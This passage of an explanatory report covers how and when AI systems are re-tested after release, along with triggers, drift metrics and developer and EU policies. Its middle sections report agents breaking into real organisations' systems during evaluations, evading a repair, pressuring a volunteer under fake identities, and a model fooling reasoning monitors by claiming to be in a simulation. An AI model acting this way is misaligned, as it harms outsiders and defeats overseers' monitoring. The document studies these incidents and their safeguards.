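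Prepared tests are a poor way to track rare failures, because detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.35 million prompts per version. Monitoring has a big advantage because it can draw on far more messages. If 500 million people a week each sent a chatbot one message, it would receive about 3 million an hour. But monitoring needs a classifier to pick out the failures. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless replies, and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it will raise about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

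### Scarce testers, urgent fixes and leaked questions

Re-testing also competes for a small number of experts. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, outside testers often share a single connection to a new model and soon reach its usage limit. EquiStamp, a testing company, was asked to build a harder hacking benchmark from unpublished software flaws, and its chief executive said one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says testing periods are short because access is voluntary, so testers have to stay on good terms with developers.

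A rule requiring frequent re-tests would increase the demand for expert testers without increasing the supply. However, software can repeat many old tests, which leaves experts free to write new ones and investigate unexpected results. Outsiders may also find testing easier in some ways after release, because they can often buy access to the product and have no launch date to meet.

Another worry is that a full evaluation before every change would delay urgent fixes. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI rewrote the model's system prompt within days. Waiting weeks for outside testers would have left hundreds of millions of people with the sycophantic version. A provider can avoid this delay by releasing an urgent fix first, testing it afterwards and staying ready to undo it.

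The fix still needs a quick test. In early July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had misused an internal service, and it rebuilt the service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the repair was completed on July 8, and the agents found a new way to reach the internet the same day. Trying to break the rebuilt service might have exposed the weakness in time, and would have taken far less work than a complete re-evaluation.

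Frequent testing can also make a test less reliable. Anyone who tests a model through its provider's API sends the provider the questions, which may end up in training data. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, the companies may be training on it. If half of a test has leaked and a model now answers that half perfectly, its measured failure rate will stay at 1% even if its failure rate on unseen questions has doubled from 1% to 2%.

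Testers can limit the damage by keeping some questions private and replacing a share of them each time, but in a review that Hugging Face cites, 12 of 17 agent benchmarks had no adequate set of held-back tasks. New questions may be harder than the ones they replace, so testers have to run them on the old version of the system too before attributing a lower score to the new version.

### When the test does the harm

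Some evaluations have harmed people who had nothing to do with them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026, they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI. The agents also took control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data and products were unaffected, but it delayed some training while it dealt with the incident.

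The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

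AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents were deliberately given internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. One agent used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but admits it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

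Meta confirmed a similar incident to Fortune (2026), after the security company Irregular accidentally gave a Meta model internet access. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that Google has also confirmed that a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May. According to SC Media, Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to a single problem in one evaluation scenario. SC Media recommends that customers get a contractual right to be told about such faults. A faulty test environment is particularly dangerous in a programme of repeated tests, because the fault can cause harm in every run.

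Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. It soon restarted the internal ones, but suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for longer. During that time, outside testers could not measure how dangerous the cyber capabilities of the company's next models were. By August 31, Anthropic had resumed the external evaluations under new conditions. Test environments must normally have no internet access, the instructions must state what is off limits, and a live monitor must be able to stop a run.

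Most re-testing is much less risky than this, because it involves sending prompts to a chatbot and grading the replies. The incidents involved agents with tools, a difficult goal and reduced safeguards. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked its three main incidents. Re-testing a product as customers receive it is therefore safer, but it does not measure the most the model could do without its safeguards.

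### Alarms that nobody acts on

The same incidents show the risk of relying on monitoring. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July repair did not know about the board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Anthropic staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

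AISI responded faster. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28 and stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, though the misbehaviour had begun on July 25. AISI now plans to monitor evaluations as they run.

Searching old records is also a large job. To check for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents, which spanned seven runs, and nothing else as severe. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

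### Moving the effort earlier

METR argues that developers should put more effort into the period before release, including the time when only their own staff use the model. An AI model can be stolen or misused during that period, so testing just before release suits it less well than it suits a car, where most of the danger begins when customers drive it. METR therefore recommends forecasting a model's capabilities before training it, testing for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use, and monitoring the model inside the company.

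The 2026 Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A programme for re-testing released products would not have included it. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued on X that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can already do harm during training or internal tests.

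But early tests cannot cover a filter that the provider loosens six months after launch, or tools that a customer adds. If a developer has only one team of experts, it should probably assign that team to test its next model and use automated tests and monitoring for the released one. A customer usually gets access only after release, so it can test only the released model.

### Where each argument is strongest

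Frequent re-testing is easiest to justify for a text product, such as a customer-service chatbot, that customers reach through an alias. The provider may replace the model behind the alias at any time, running a few thousand prompts costs little, and software can grade most of the answers. The failures must be common enough to measure, perhaps one in 100, and somebody needs the authority to restore the old version or switch the product off.

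The case for continuous re-testing is much weaker for a fixed snapshot with the same tools, filters and users. Week-to-week differences in score would be mostly luck, and the money would be better spent on new attacks. There are also strong objections to re-testing hacking agents without safeguards, because they are expensive to run and can harm outsiders if the test environment has a fault. Random prompts are also of little use against very rare disasters, so the provider would do better to search for the conditions that could cause one, monitor real use and limit what the model can access.

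## Which changes should trigger a new evaluation?

A provider can't repeat every test after every edit, so it needs a re-evaluation trigger, a rule specifying which changes or dates require new evidence. Laws and company policies often use terms such as "material change" or "substantial modification". Abraham and Bucknall point out that few of these laws and policies tie the terms to a measurable change in behaviour, which leaves providers to decide whether a new filter or system prompt counts.

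### Seven possible triggers

| Trigger | What it can miss | How a provider can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | A harmful change made the day after a test | Schedule risky changes just after the test |
| Added training compute | New prompts, filters and tools | Split the training into runs that each stay under the limit |
| Measured capability gain | Weaker safeguards, and abilities outside the benchmark | Test with a poor scaffold or a small budget |
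| Behavioural drift | Rare failures, and faults that both versions share | Keep the answers to the reference prompts stable |
| Changed component | New attacks and new users | Describe a major change as routine maintenance |
| New use | Gradual change among existing users | Define the approved use very broadly |
| Incident | Failures that nobody notices or reports | Define "incident" narrowly |

Capability gain and drift are the only two changes that no one can detect without a test. A provider knows when it has replaced a filter, but it has to run a set of prompts to find out that the system now refuses fewer of them. A practical rule therefore ties these tests to something easy to observe, such as a date or a changed component.

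Training compute is also easy to observe, and the European Commission's guidelines include an indicative compute threshold for modified models. Abraham and Bucknall note that this threshold mainly covers fine-tuning. A provider can loosen a filter without any training. Even ordinary fine-tuning, which takes little compute, can weaken a model's safety, as *SafeAnchor* reports.

Any threshold also lets small changes add up. If a rule requires a new evaluation when an update changes the outcome of more than 3% of test requests, a provider could make ten updates that each change 2.4%. If each update affected different requests, 24% of outcomes would have changed without a new evaluation. This can happen through ordinary maintenance, even if the provider isn't trying to avoid the rule. To prevent it, the provider should compare each update with the last fully evaluated version as well as the previous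 version.

Providers can also tune a system to a known set of reference prompts while its behaviour changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the reference prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they expect this would only reduce the problem.

### Abraham and Bucknall's three-part proposal

Abraham and Bucknall would replace "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each leading to a different duty:

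- A capability trigger leads to a full re-evaluation. It applies if a change moves benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous capability that the system didn't have before.
- A drift trigger leads to updated documentation. It applies if answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set threshold. The system might, for example, start to break a required output format more often.
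- A component trigger leads to an entry in a public log within a fixed period. It applies if the provider changes the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget for answers, or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens).

They describe their numerical thresholds as illustrative and expect regulators and providers to negotiate the real ones. They also leave open which behaviours matter most, because that is partly a question of values.

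The main attraction of this proposal is that the work it requires depends on the change. A provider that corrects a spelling mistake in its system prompt has to log the edit but does not have to repeat its biology tests. The weakness is that logging a change doesn't trigger a test, so a provider that replaces a filter has to repeat the full evaluation only if somebody finds that refusals have changed significantly. The proposal would be stronger if providers also had to run the fixed safety prompts after every logged change, which costs little for a text product.

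All three triggers also require the provider to change something. A new jailbreak or a new group of users can make old results misleading without setting off any of them. The proposal applies mainly to models that a provider hosts, not to open-weight models.

Providers are likely to object to the cost, the extra audits and the loss of freedom to make changes quietly. Abraham and Bucknall respond that the aviation, pharmaceutical and medical-device industries already work under similar rules, although they don't claim the risks are the same.

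### Measuring drift between two versions

*RADE* proposes a simple drift statistic for comparing consecutive versions of a system. A tester sorts each response into a type of outcome, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person, or authorising an action. The statistic is

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)],

where g₁(x) is the type of outcome that the old version gives for request x, and g₂(x) is the type that the new version gives. D is therefore the probability that the two versions give different types of outcome for the same request.

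Suppose a tester runs 1,000 regression cases on both versions, and the type of response differs in 24 of them. D is 24/1,000, or 2.4%. In 19 of the 24, the old version refused and the new one answered. The other five are harmless requests that the old version answered and the new one refused.

The tester has to know what the 19 requests were to judge whether safety fell. Suppose the regression set contains 200 harmful requests and 800 harmless ones. The table compares the two extreme possibilities.

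| | Old version | New version, if all 19 were harmless | New version, if all 19 were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (of 200) | 2 (1.0%) | 2 (1.0%) | 21 (10.5%) |
| Harmless requests refused (of 800) | 40 (5.0%) | 26 (3.3%) | 45 (5.6%) |
| D | – | 2.4% | 2.4% |

If all 19 were harmless, the update made the system more useful, and the system answers no more harmful requests than before. If all 19 were harmful, it now answers about ten times as many harmful requests. There could also be a mixture. Some of the new answers to harmful requests may be safe, for instance if the system explains a danger without giving instructions. Somebody has to read the 24 pairs of responses to find out, which is much less work than reading all 1,000.

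Chance alone can produce a D above zero, so the tester should also run the old version twice and compare the two runs. The direction of the changes also helps show whether the versions differ. If they were identical, changes from refusal to answer would be as likely as changes from answer to refusal, and a split at least as uneven as 19 to 5 would occur only about 0.7% of the time. The new version therefore probably refuses less often, but this calculation does not show whether it should.

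A low D can also mislead. If both versions answer a question about a benefit payment but the new one gives the wrong amount, the type of outcome is the same and D doesn't change. D is also zero if both versions give the same dangerous answer. *RADE* therefore recommends scoring correctness separately, reporting errors by severity, and testing each update on a fresh set of requests as well as the persistent one. D on a regression set also differs from D in real use if the set contains more difficult requests than users normally send.

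### Re-testing only the evidence that changed

A provider or customer can save work by reusing the results that an update does not affect. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats the case for using an AI system as a chain of claims. The chain may run from a benchmark result to a claim about the model, then to claims about the product, the product's work after a person has checked it, and finally the consequences. Each piece of evidence covers a particular object, group of cases, set of conditions, outcome and period.

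Reynolds argues that an update reopens only the links whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. In one example, an imaginary law firm tests an assistant on 200 research requests about termination clauses. After lawyers review the assistant's memos, one of the 200 still has a serious defect. At 95% confidence, the true rate of serious defects is below 2.35%, which is within the 3% the firm has decided to accept.

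If the firm then gets a new version of the model, this result doesn't apply to the new version. The firm has to produce new memos and count their defects, but it can keep its rules for choosing requests, its lists of the court decisions that each memo should cite, and its scoring method. Reusing the lists saves expensive lawyers' time, because two lawyers prepared each list independently before seeing the assistant's work.

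It is less clear whether the firm can keep its evidence about human review. Reynolds warns that two well-supported results may not combine, because the share of errors reviewers catch can depend on the kind of errors the system makes. Suppose the old model produces 100 defective drafts, 80 with invented citations and 20 that omit an important case. If reviewers catch 90% of the invented citations and 20% of the omissions, they catch 76 defects and miss 24.

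A new model produces 50 defective drafts, of which 40 omit an important case and 10 contain invented citations. The same reviewers catch 17 and miss 33. A firm that assumed they would still catch 76% of defects would have expected them to miss 12. Final quality got worse even though the model produced half as many defective drafts and the review procedure stayed the same. An update can therefore be a reason to retest something it didn't directly change, such as the review procedure.

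Testers need results for individual cases to spot such effects. Reynolds cites a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. Because gains and losses mostly cancelled out, a trigger based only on the average would have missed most of this movement.

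Partial re-testing also requires knowing what changed. If a provider announces only that it has "improved" its model, a customer can't tell which results still apply. Reynolds recommends a narrower or conditional approval in that case, and says some uses may be impractical if models change too quickly. The law firm in the paper and its results are invented, so the argument shows which evidence a tester could logically keep, but not how much money this would save.

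### A precedent from medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets makers of medical devices get some changes approved in advance. Normally, a maker has to resubmit a device if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This could mean repeated reviews for AI software that a company wants to improve often. In December 2022, Congress passed a law creating an alternative, called a predetermined change control plan.

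The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of the specific changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol includes acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets before making the changes. The 2025 edition keeps this structure.

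For example, a company that makes software for detecting skin cancer might plan to retrain it on pictures from new cameras. In the plan, the company would state which test images it will use and what share of cancers the new version must detect. The FDA reviews the plan together with the original device. If it authorises the plan, the company can release a retrained version that meets the criteria without another submission. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

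The system also has some protection against small changes that add up. Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2023) reports that the draft guidance asked makers to assess how each change affects the others and the combined effect of all the changes. Some new devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires the new device to be compared with the version of the older device that existed before any changes under that plan.

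According to Healthcare Dive, the FDA has authorised change plans through three different routes to market. This is good evidence that companies and a regulator can agree on tests before a change, but only data on how devices with such plans performed afterwards could show whether they have stayed safe.

The comparison between devices and general-purpose AI is weakest where it depends on intended use. Changes under a plan must stay within a device's intended use, which is a clear limit for software that examines skin but not for a chatbot that answers questions, writes code and operates other software. A city's benefits assistant is more like such a device, because the city can say what the assistant is for.

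It is also hard to describe in advance what a new version of a large model will do. A device maker can plan for a new camera, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update would have met fixed acceptance criteria that didn't cover sycophancy.

Another difference is that a device maker decides when to release a new version, but a company that builds its product on someone else's model may not have that control. If the company uses an alias, the provider can replace the model before the company has run the tests in its plan. Change plans also cover only the maker's own changes, not what to do when attackers find a new jailbreak.

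### One assistant, five changes

A city might use a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit. The chatbot searches the city's documents, refuses to give out information about other people, and passes urgent cases to staff. It uses a fixed snapshot of a commercial model and a separate filter. Before launch, the city tested it on 1,000 requests in English, compared its answers with those of benefits officers, tried to bypass its safeguards, and checked that it would pass somebody facing eviction to staff.

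Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, suggests testing each risk in the part of the system most directly responsible for it, whether that is the filters, the prompts and document retrieval, or the surrounding application. The framework also includes a fixed set of regression tests that runs automatically after a change of model, prompt, retrieval ranking or document collection. These tests are meant to catch broken requirements, such as a missing fact or a weaker refusal, while allowing different wording. Zhou's list of triggers leaves out new tools and new users, so the city has to add them.

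The table treats each change separately and assumes that the rest of the system stays the same.

| Change | What to re-test | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | Accuracy, refusals, resistance to attacks, and transfer of urgent cases to staff | Test requests, officers' answers, scoring rules, and results for the filter alone |
| Edited system prompt | The full regression set, with extra tests of the behaviour that the edit was meant to change | The provider's capability results for the snapshot, and results for the filter alone |
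| New tool that updates residents' records | Permission checks, hidden instructions, complete tasks, and a sample of ordinary questions | Results for ordinary questions, if the sample shows no change |
| Replaced filter | Harmful requests that get through, harmless requests that it blocks, and attacks on the whole system | Results for the model without a filter, and officers' ratings of answers that the new filter leaves unchanged |
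| New user group that writes in Spanish | Accuracy, refusals, filtering and transfer to staff, using requests from Spanish speakers | Results for English speakers, scoring rules, and the benefit rules behind the officers' answers |

The new snapshot requires rechecking the most evidence because it can change every answer. The city should also look for a system card that covers the new snapshot. It can still use the filter's earlier results, but only as evidence about the filter on its own. The new model may make different mistakes from the old one, and the filter may be worse at catching them, just as the lawyers were worse at catching omissions.

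Even a system prompt edit that looks minor applies to every conversation. If the city tells the chatbot to refuse less often, the city might see the 24 changed outcomes from the earlier example. It should then read all 24 pairs and check whether any of the 19 new answers reveals somebody's personal information. It doesn't need to repeat the provider's tests of what the snapshot can do at its best, because the snapshot hasn't changed.

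With the new tool, the chatbot could change the wrong person's address, a failure that the original tests couldn't have found. The city should test this on copies of records, including some with hidden instructions. It should also repeat a sample of ordinary questions, because the tool's description becomes part of the model's input and could affect other answers.

The city needs to test the new filter for both harmful requests it lets through and legitimate requests it blocks. A filter that blocks every message about violence would stop some harmful requests, but it could also block a resident who needs a new home because of domestic violence. The city can keep its results from testing the unfiltered model, since the filter doesn't affect them.

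The Spanish-speaking residents would not set off any of Abraham and Bucknall's triggers, because the system itself hasn't changed. The rules for housing benefit are the same in both languages, so the officers don't have to work out the right answers again. But translating the English test questions isn't enough, because Spanish speakers may ask about different problems or describe them differently. The city should first collect some of their real questions, perhaps through a small trial in which staff check every answer.

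If several changes arrive together, the city should also test the complete updated system. Keeping the old version available lets the city compare the two and switch back if necessary. It also needs to test regularly to catch new attacks and unannounced changes.

An incident should also trigger retesting, even if nothing has changed since launch. If the chatbot gives a resident's address to a neighbour, the city should add the neighbour's request to the regression set and repeat its privacy tests.

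## What do developers' policies and the law require after release?

A city can decide when to retest its chatbot, but whether the provider retests the underlying model depends on the provider's safety policy and, for the largest developers, on laws in the EU and a few US states. Most of these rules require a developer to update a document on a fixed date or when something important changes, but few clearly require a new test.

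The rules also deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's voluntary policy, sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Smaller harms, such as a chatbot giving a resident's address to a neighbour, fall far below both thresholds.

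### Anthropic's move from test intervals to Risk Reports

Anthropic has had a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk since September 2023 and has twice loosened its rules on repeating tests. The policy first required Anthropic to evaluate its models every three months. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished the tests three days late, and says the extra time improved them. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one had made its teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones. The argument is plausible, since Anthropic also admits in the log that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques.

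The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had two triggers for a full assessment. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. The other was six months' worth of fine-tuning and better elicitation, including new scaffolds. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect.

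These triggers applied to existing models as well as new ones. If Anthropic had fully assessed its best model in January and no other model since, a new assessment would have been due in July, even if the model's weights had not changed. The policy therefore accounted for better scaffolds, which can make an old capability result misleading.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped both triggers. The policy gives no specific reason; the closest is a remark that Anthropic cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

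Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports instead. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 8, requires one every three to six months. Each report covers all the models publicly available on a chosen date, along with some internal ones. It must describe the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards in place and how well they work, and Anthropic's view of the remaining risk. Anthropic can analyse similar models together.

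For a customer who uses an older snapshot, Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports is in some ways better than its previous policy. The reports cover every public model rather than only the most capable, and they address safeguards as well as capabilities. Anthropic also wants them to remain applicable for several months, which is more than it claims for its system cards. But the policy doesn't explicitly require new evaluations. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the risks, but it could apparently meet that commitment by reanalysing old results.

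A change can also go unreported for about seven months. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on January 1 that describes its safeguards as of December 2, the earliest date the policy allows, and then weakens a filter on December 3. The next report might not appear until July 1. In the meantime, Anthropic is supposed to keep its practices in line with the last report or track noteworthy deviations. It is also supposed to try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk.

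Anthropic must produce an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is the public release of a model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is a finding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, after which Anthropic has 30 days to publish. Both cases concern more dangerous models, so a new jailbreak for a model already on sale does not require an extra analysis.

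Anthropic makes a separate commitment on jailbreaks in version 3.0 of its policy. It commits to maintain or improve its existing protections for models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include attacks by its own testers, payments to outsiders who report weaknesses, and intelligence about real attackers. This is the closest the policy comes to continuous re-testing, although Anthropic says it can't guarantee success against attackers who keep adapting.

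### What happens after a bad result

Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had also committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy makes this less definite. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the risks are acceptable, and Anthropic must explain in its Risk Report why the benefits justify them. Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment only when it has a significant lead in highly capable models or when all its competitors in that class have strong safety measures. It may also pause in other cases.

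Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions. Both can be right, because a unilateral pause might do little for the world's safety, but a buyer or employee who had counted on one would still have lost that assurance.

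The new version also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic says missing these goals would reflect poorly on the company, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, so a buyer who cites the policy needs to say which version. Anthropic keeps the old versions online and lists what changed.

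### OpenAI's triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* relies on the kind of change rather than the calendar. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do
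- a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights, allowing fine-tuning or adding major features
- an incremental update with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

The change-in-deployment criterion is the most useful of these for a released model, because it covers cases where the weights stay the same. The incremental-update criterion is partly circular, because OpenAI has to measure an update's capability to know whether the increase is unexpectedly large. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

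OpenAI says it will reassess its evaluations "as needed" when elicitation improves. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The rules on testing in OpenAI's framework set no interval for either review.

This version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the document, much of which was first set out in 2023.

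OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes how the company has worked since its agents broke into Hugging Face. A model goes through three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to customers. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next. It has also started to require safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

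These reviews put more of the effort before release, as METR recommends. But release is the last stage, so the sequence includes no later review. After release, OpenAI relies on monitoring. It says it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal setting where they use tools.

Google DeepMind also replaced specific evaluation intervals with general wording. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to evaluate models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In the February 2025 version, it said instead that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models regularly.

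### How firm the promises are

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. By adopting the best existing practice on every criterion, a company could have scored 54%.

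The scores describe companies' written policies and are only weak evidence of what the companies did. A company with a vague policy might still test its released models every week.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that many gave themselves discretion with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Such flexibility may be sensible while the technology is changing quickly, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. An evaluation due "as appropriate" has no deadline, for example, whereas Anthropic's policy specified a number of months, so the company could admit to being three days late.

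The study came out before version 3 of Anthropic's policy and before OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so its scores are out of date. Anthropic has since added Risk Reports and a public roadmap but dropped its test triggers, so it is hard to say whether its score would rise or fall. The complaint about discretionary language applies equally to OpenAI's framework, under which the company "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations after an update or when it believes a model's risks have changed.

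### Outside reviewers and auditors

Developers themselves do most of the work that these policies require. Anthropic has to get a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

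A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its work shouldn't depend entirely on the company's goodwill. It gets an almost complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks it to comment publicly within 30 days. That is much longer than the three or four days Apollo and SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. However, the reviewers would be assessing Anthropic's reasoning, and the policy doesn't guarantee them access to the model to run their own tests.

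About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check doesn't cover substance, so Anthropic could pass it by publishing every report on time, even if the reports were wrong about the risk. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the result.

OpenAI leaves more to its own judgement. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, it works with outside testers if it decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and if suitable testers are available.

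In September 2026, developers made further voluntary commitments on outside auditors and on embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for long periods. The clearest progress since then is the METR team's new access at Anthropic, though it is only one team at one company. If that access extends to live products, the team could check whether customers get the filters described in the system card, which no outsider can do today.

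### The EU's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause widespread damage. These providers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify how often they must repeat an evaluation.

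The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Providers that don't sign have to show compliance some other way.

Under the Code, a provider describes its risk assessment in a Model Report and sends it to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI says it will update this report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI completes a new risk assessment before updating the report.

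OpenAI's trigger is broader than Anthropic's because a new use or an incident can set it off without any change to the model. But the word "materially" has no numerical threshold, and OpenAI initially decides whether a new tool or a successful jailbreak has undermined its reasoning enough to count.

There is also a regular check. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary in any of three cases:

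- The model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

A model can count as similarly safe only by comparison with an earlier model whose risks the provider has already found acceptable. The provider must not expect the new model to cause harm in any materially different way. The new model's scores on quick benchmarks of dangerous capabilities must be at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's, and the provider must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. Providers therefore don't have to repeat a long assessment for a smaller or weaker model, but the comparison relies heavily on quick benchmarks, which can miss what a model can do with a better scaffold.

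The six-month check may also come too late to matter for many models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.4 in March 2026, with at least two other models in between. After six months, a model may no longer be among the company's most capable, although customers who chose a fixed snapshot may still be using it. For them, the general duty to update a report when its basis has been undermined matters more than the regular check.

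Customers may not see updates to a safety assessment. OpenAI publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports when a model launches, but its framework doesn't commit it to publishing later updates. Under the framework, when OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. That list would be valuable to buyers because it would show when, by OpenAI's own account, the safety case no longer holds.

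### High-risk systems and "substantial modification"

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that public authorities use to decide who is entitled to benefits. The provider of such a system will have to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as benefits decisions, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

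These duties apply to the finished system and depend on its use rather than the model's capability. The city's chatbot might not count as high-risk while it only answers questions about housing benefit, but it probably would if the city let it decide who gets the benefit.

In this part of the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count. The FDA's predetermined change control plans work in much the same way.

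The definition is more precise than "materially undermined", but it is hard to apply to a system built on someone else's model. If the model's provider points an alias to a new snapshot, the company that built the benefits software has to work out whether its original assessment allowed for the change.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's guidelines set a different test for changes made by other companies. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Few customers who fine-tune a frontier model will come near that threshold. *SafeAnchor* found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so these customers can weaken them without taking on a model provider's duties.

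### California, New York and Illinois

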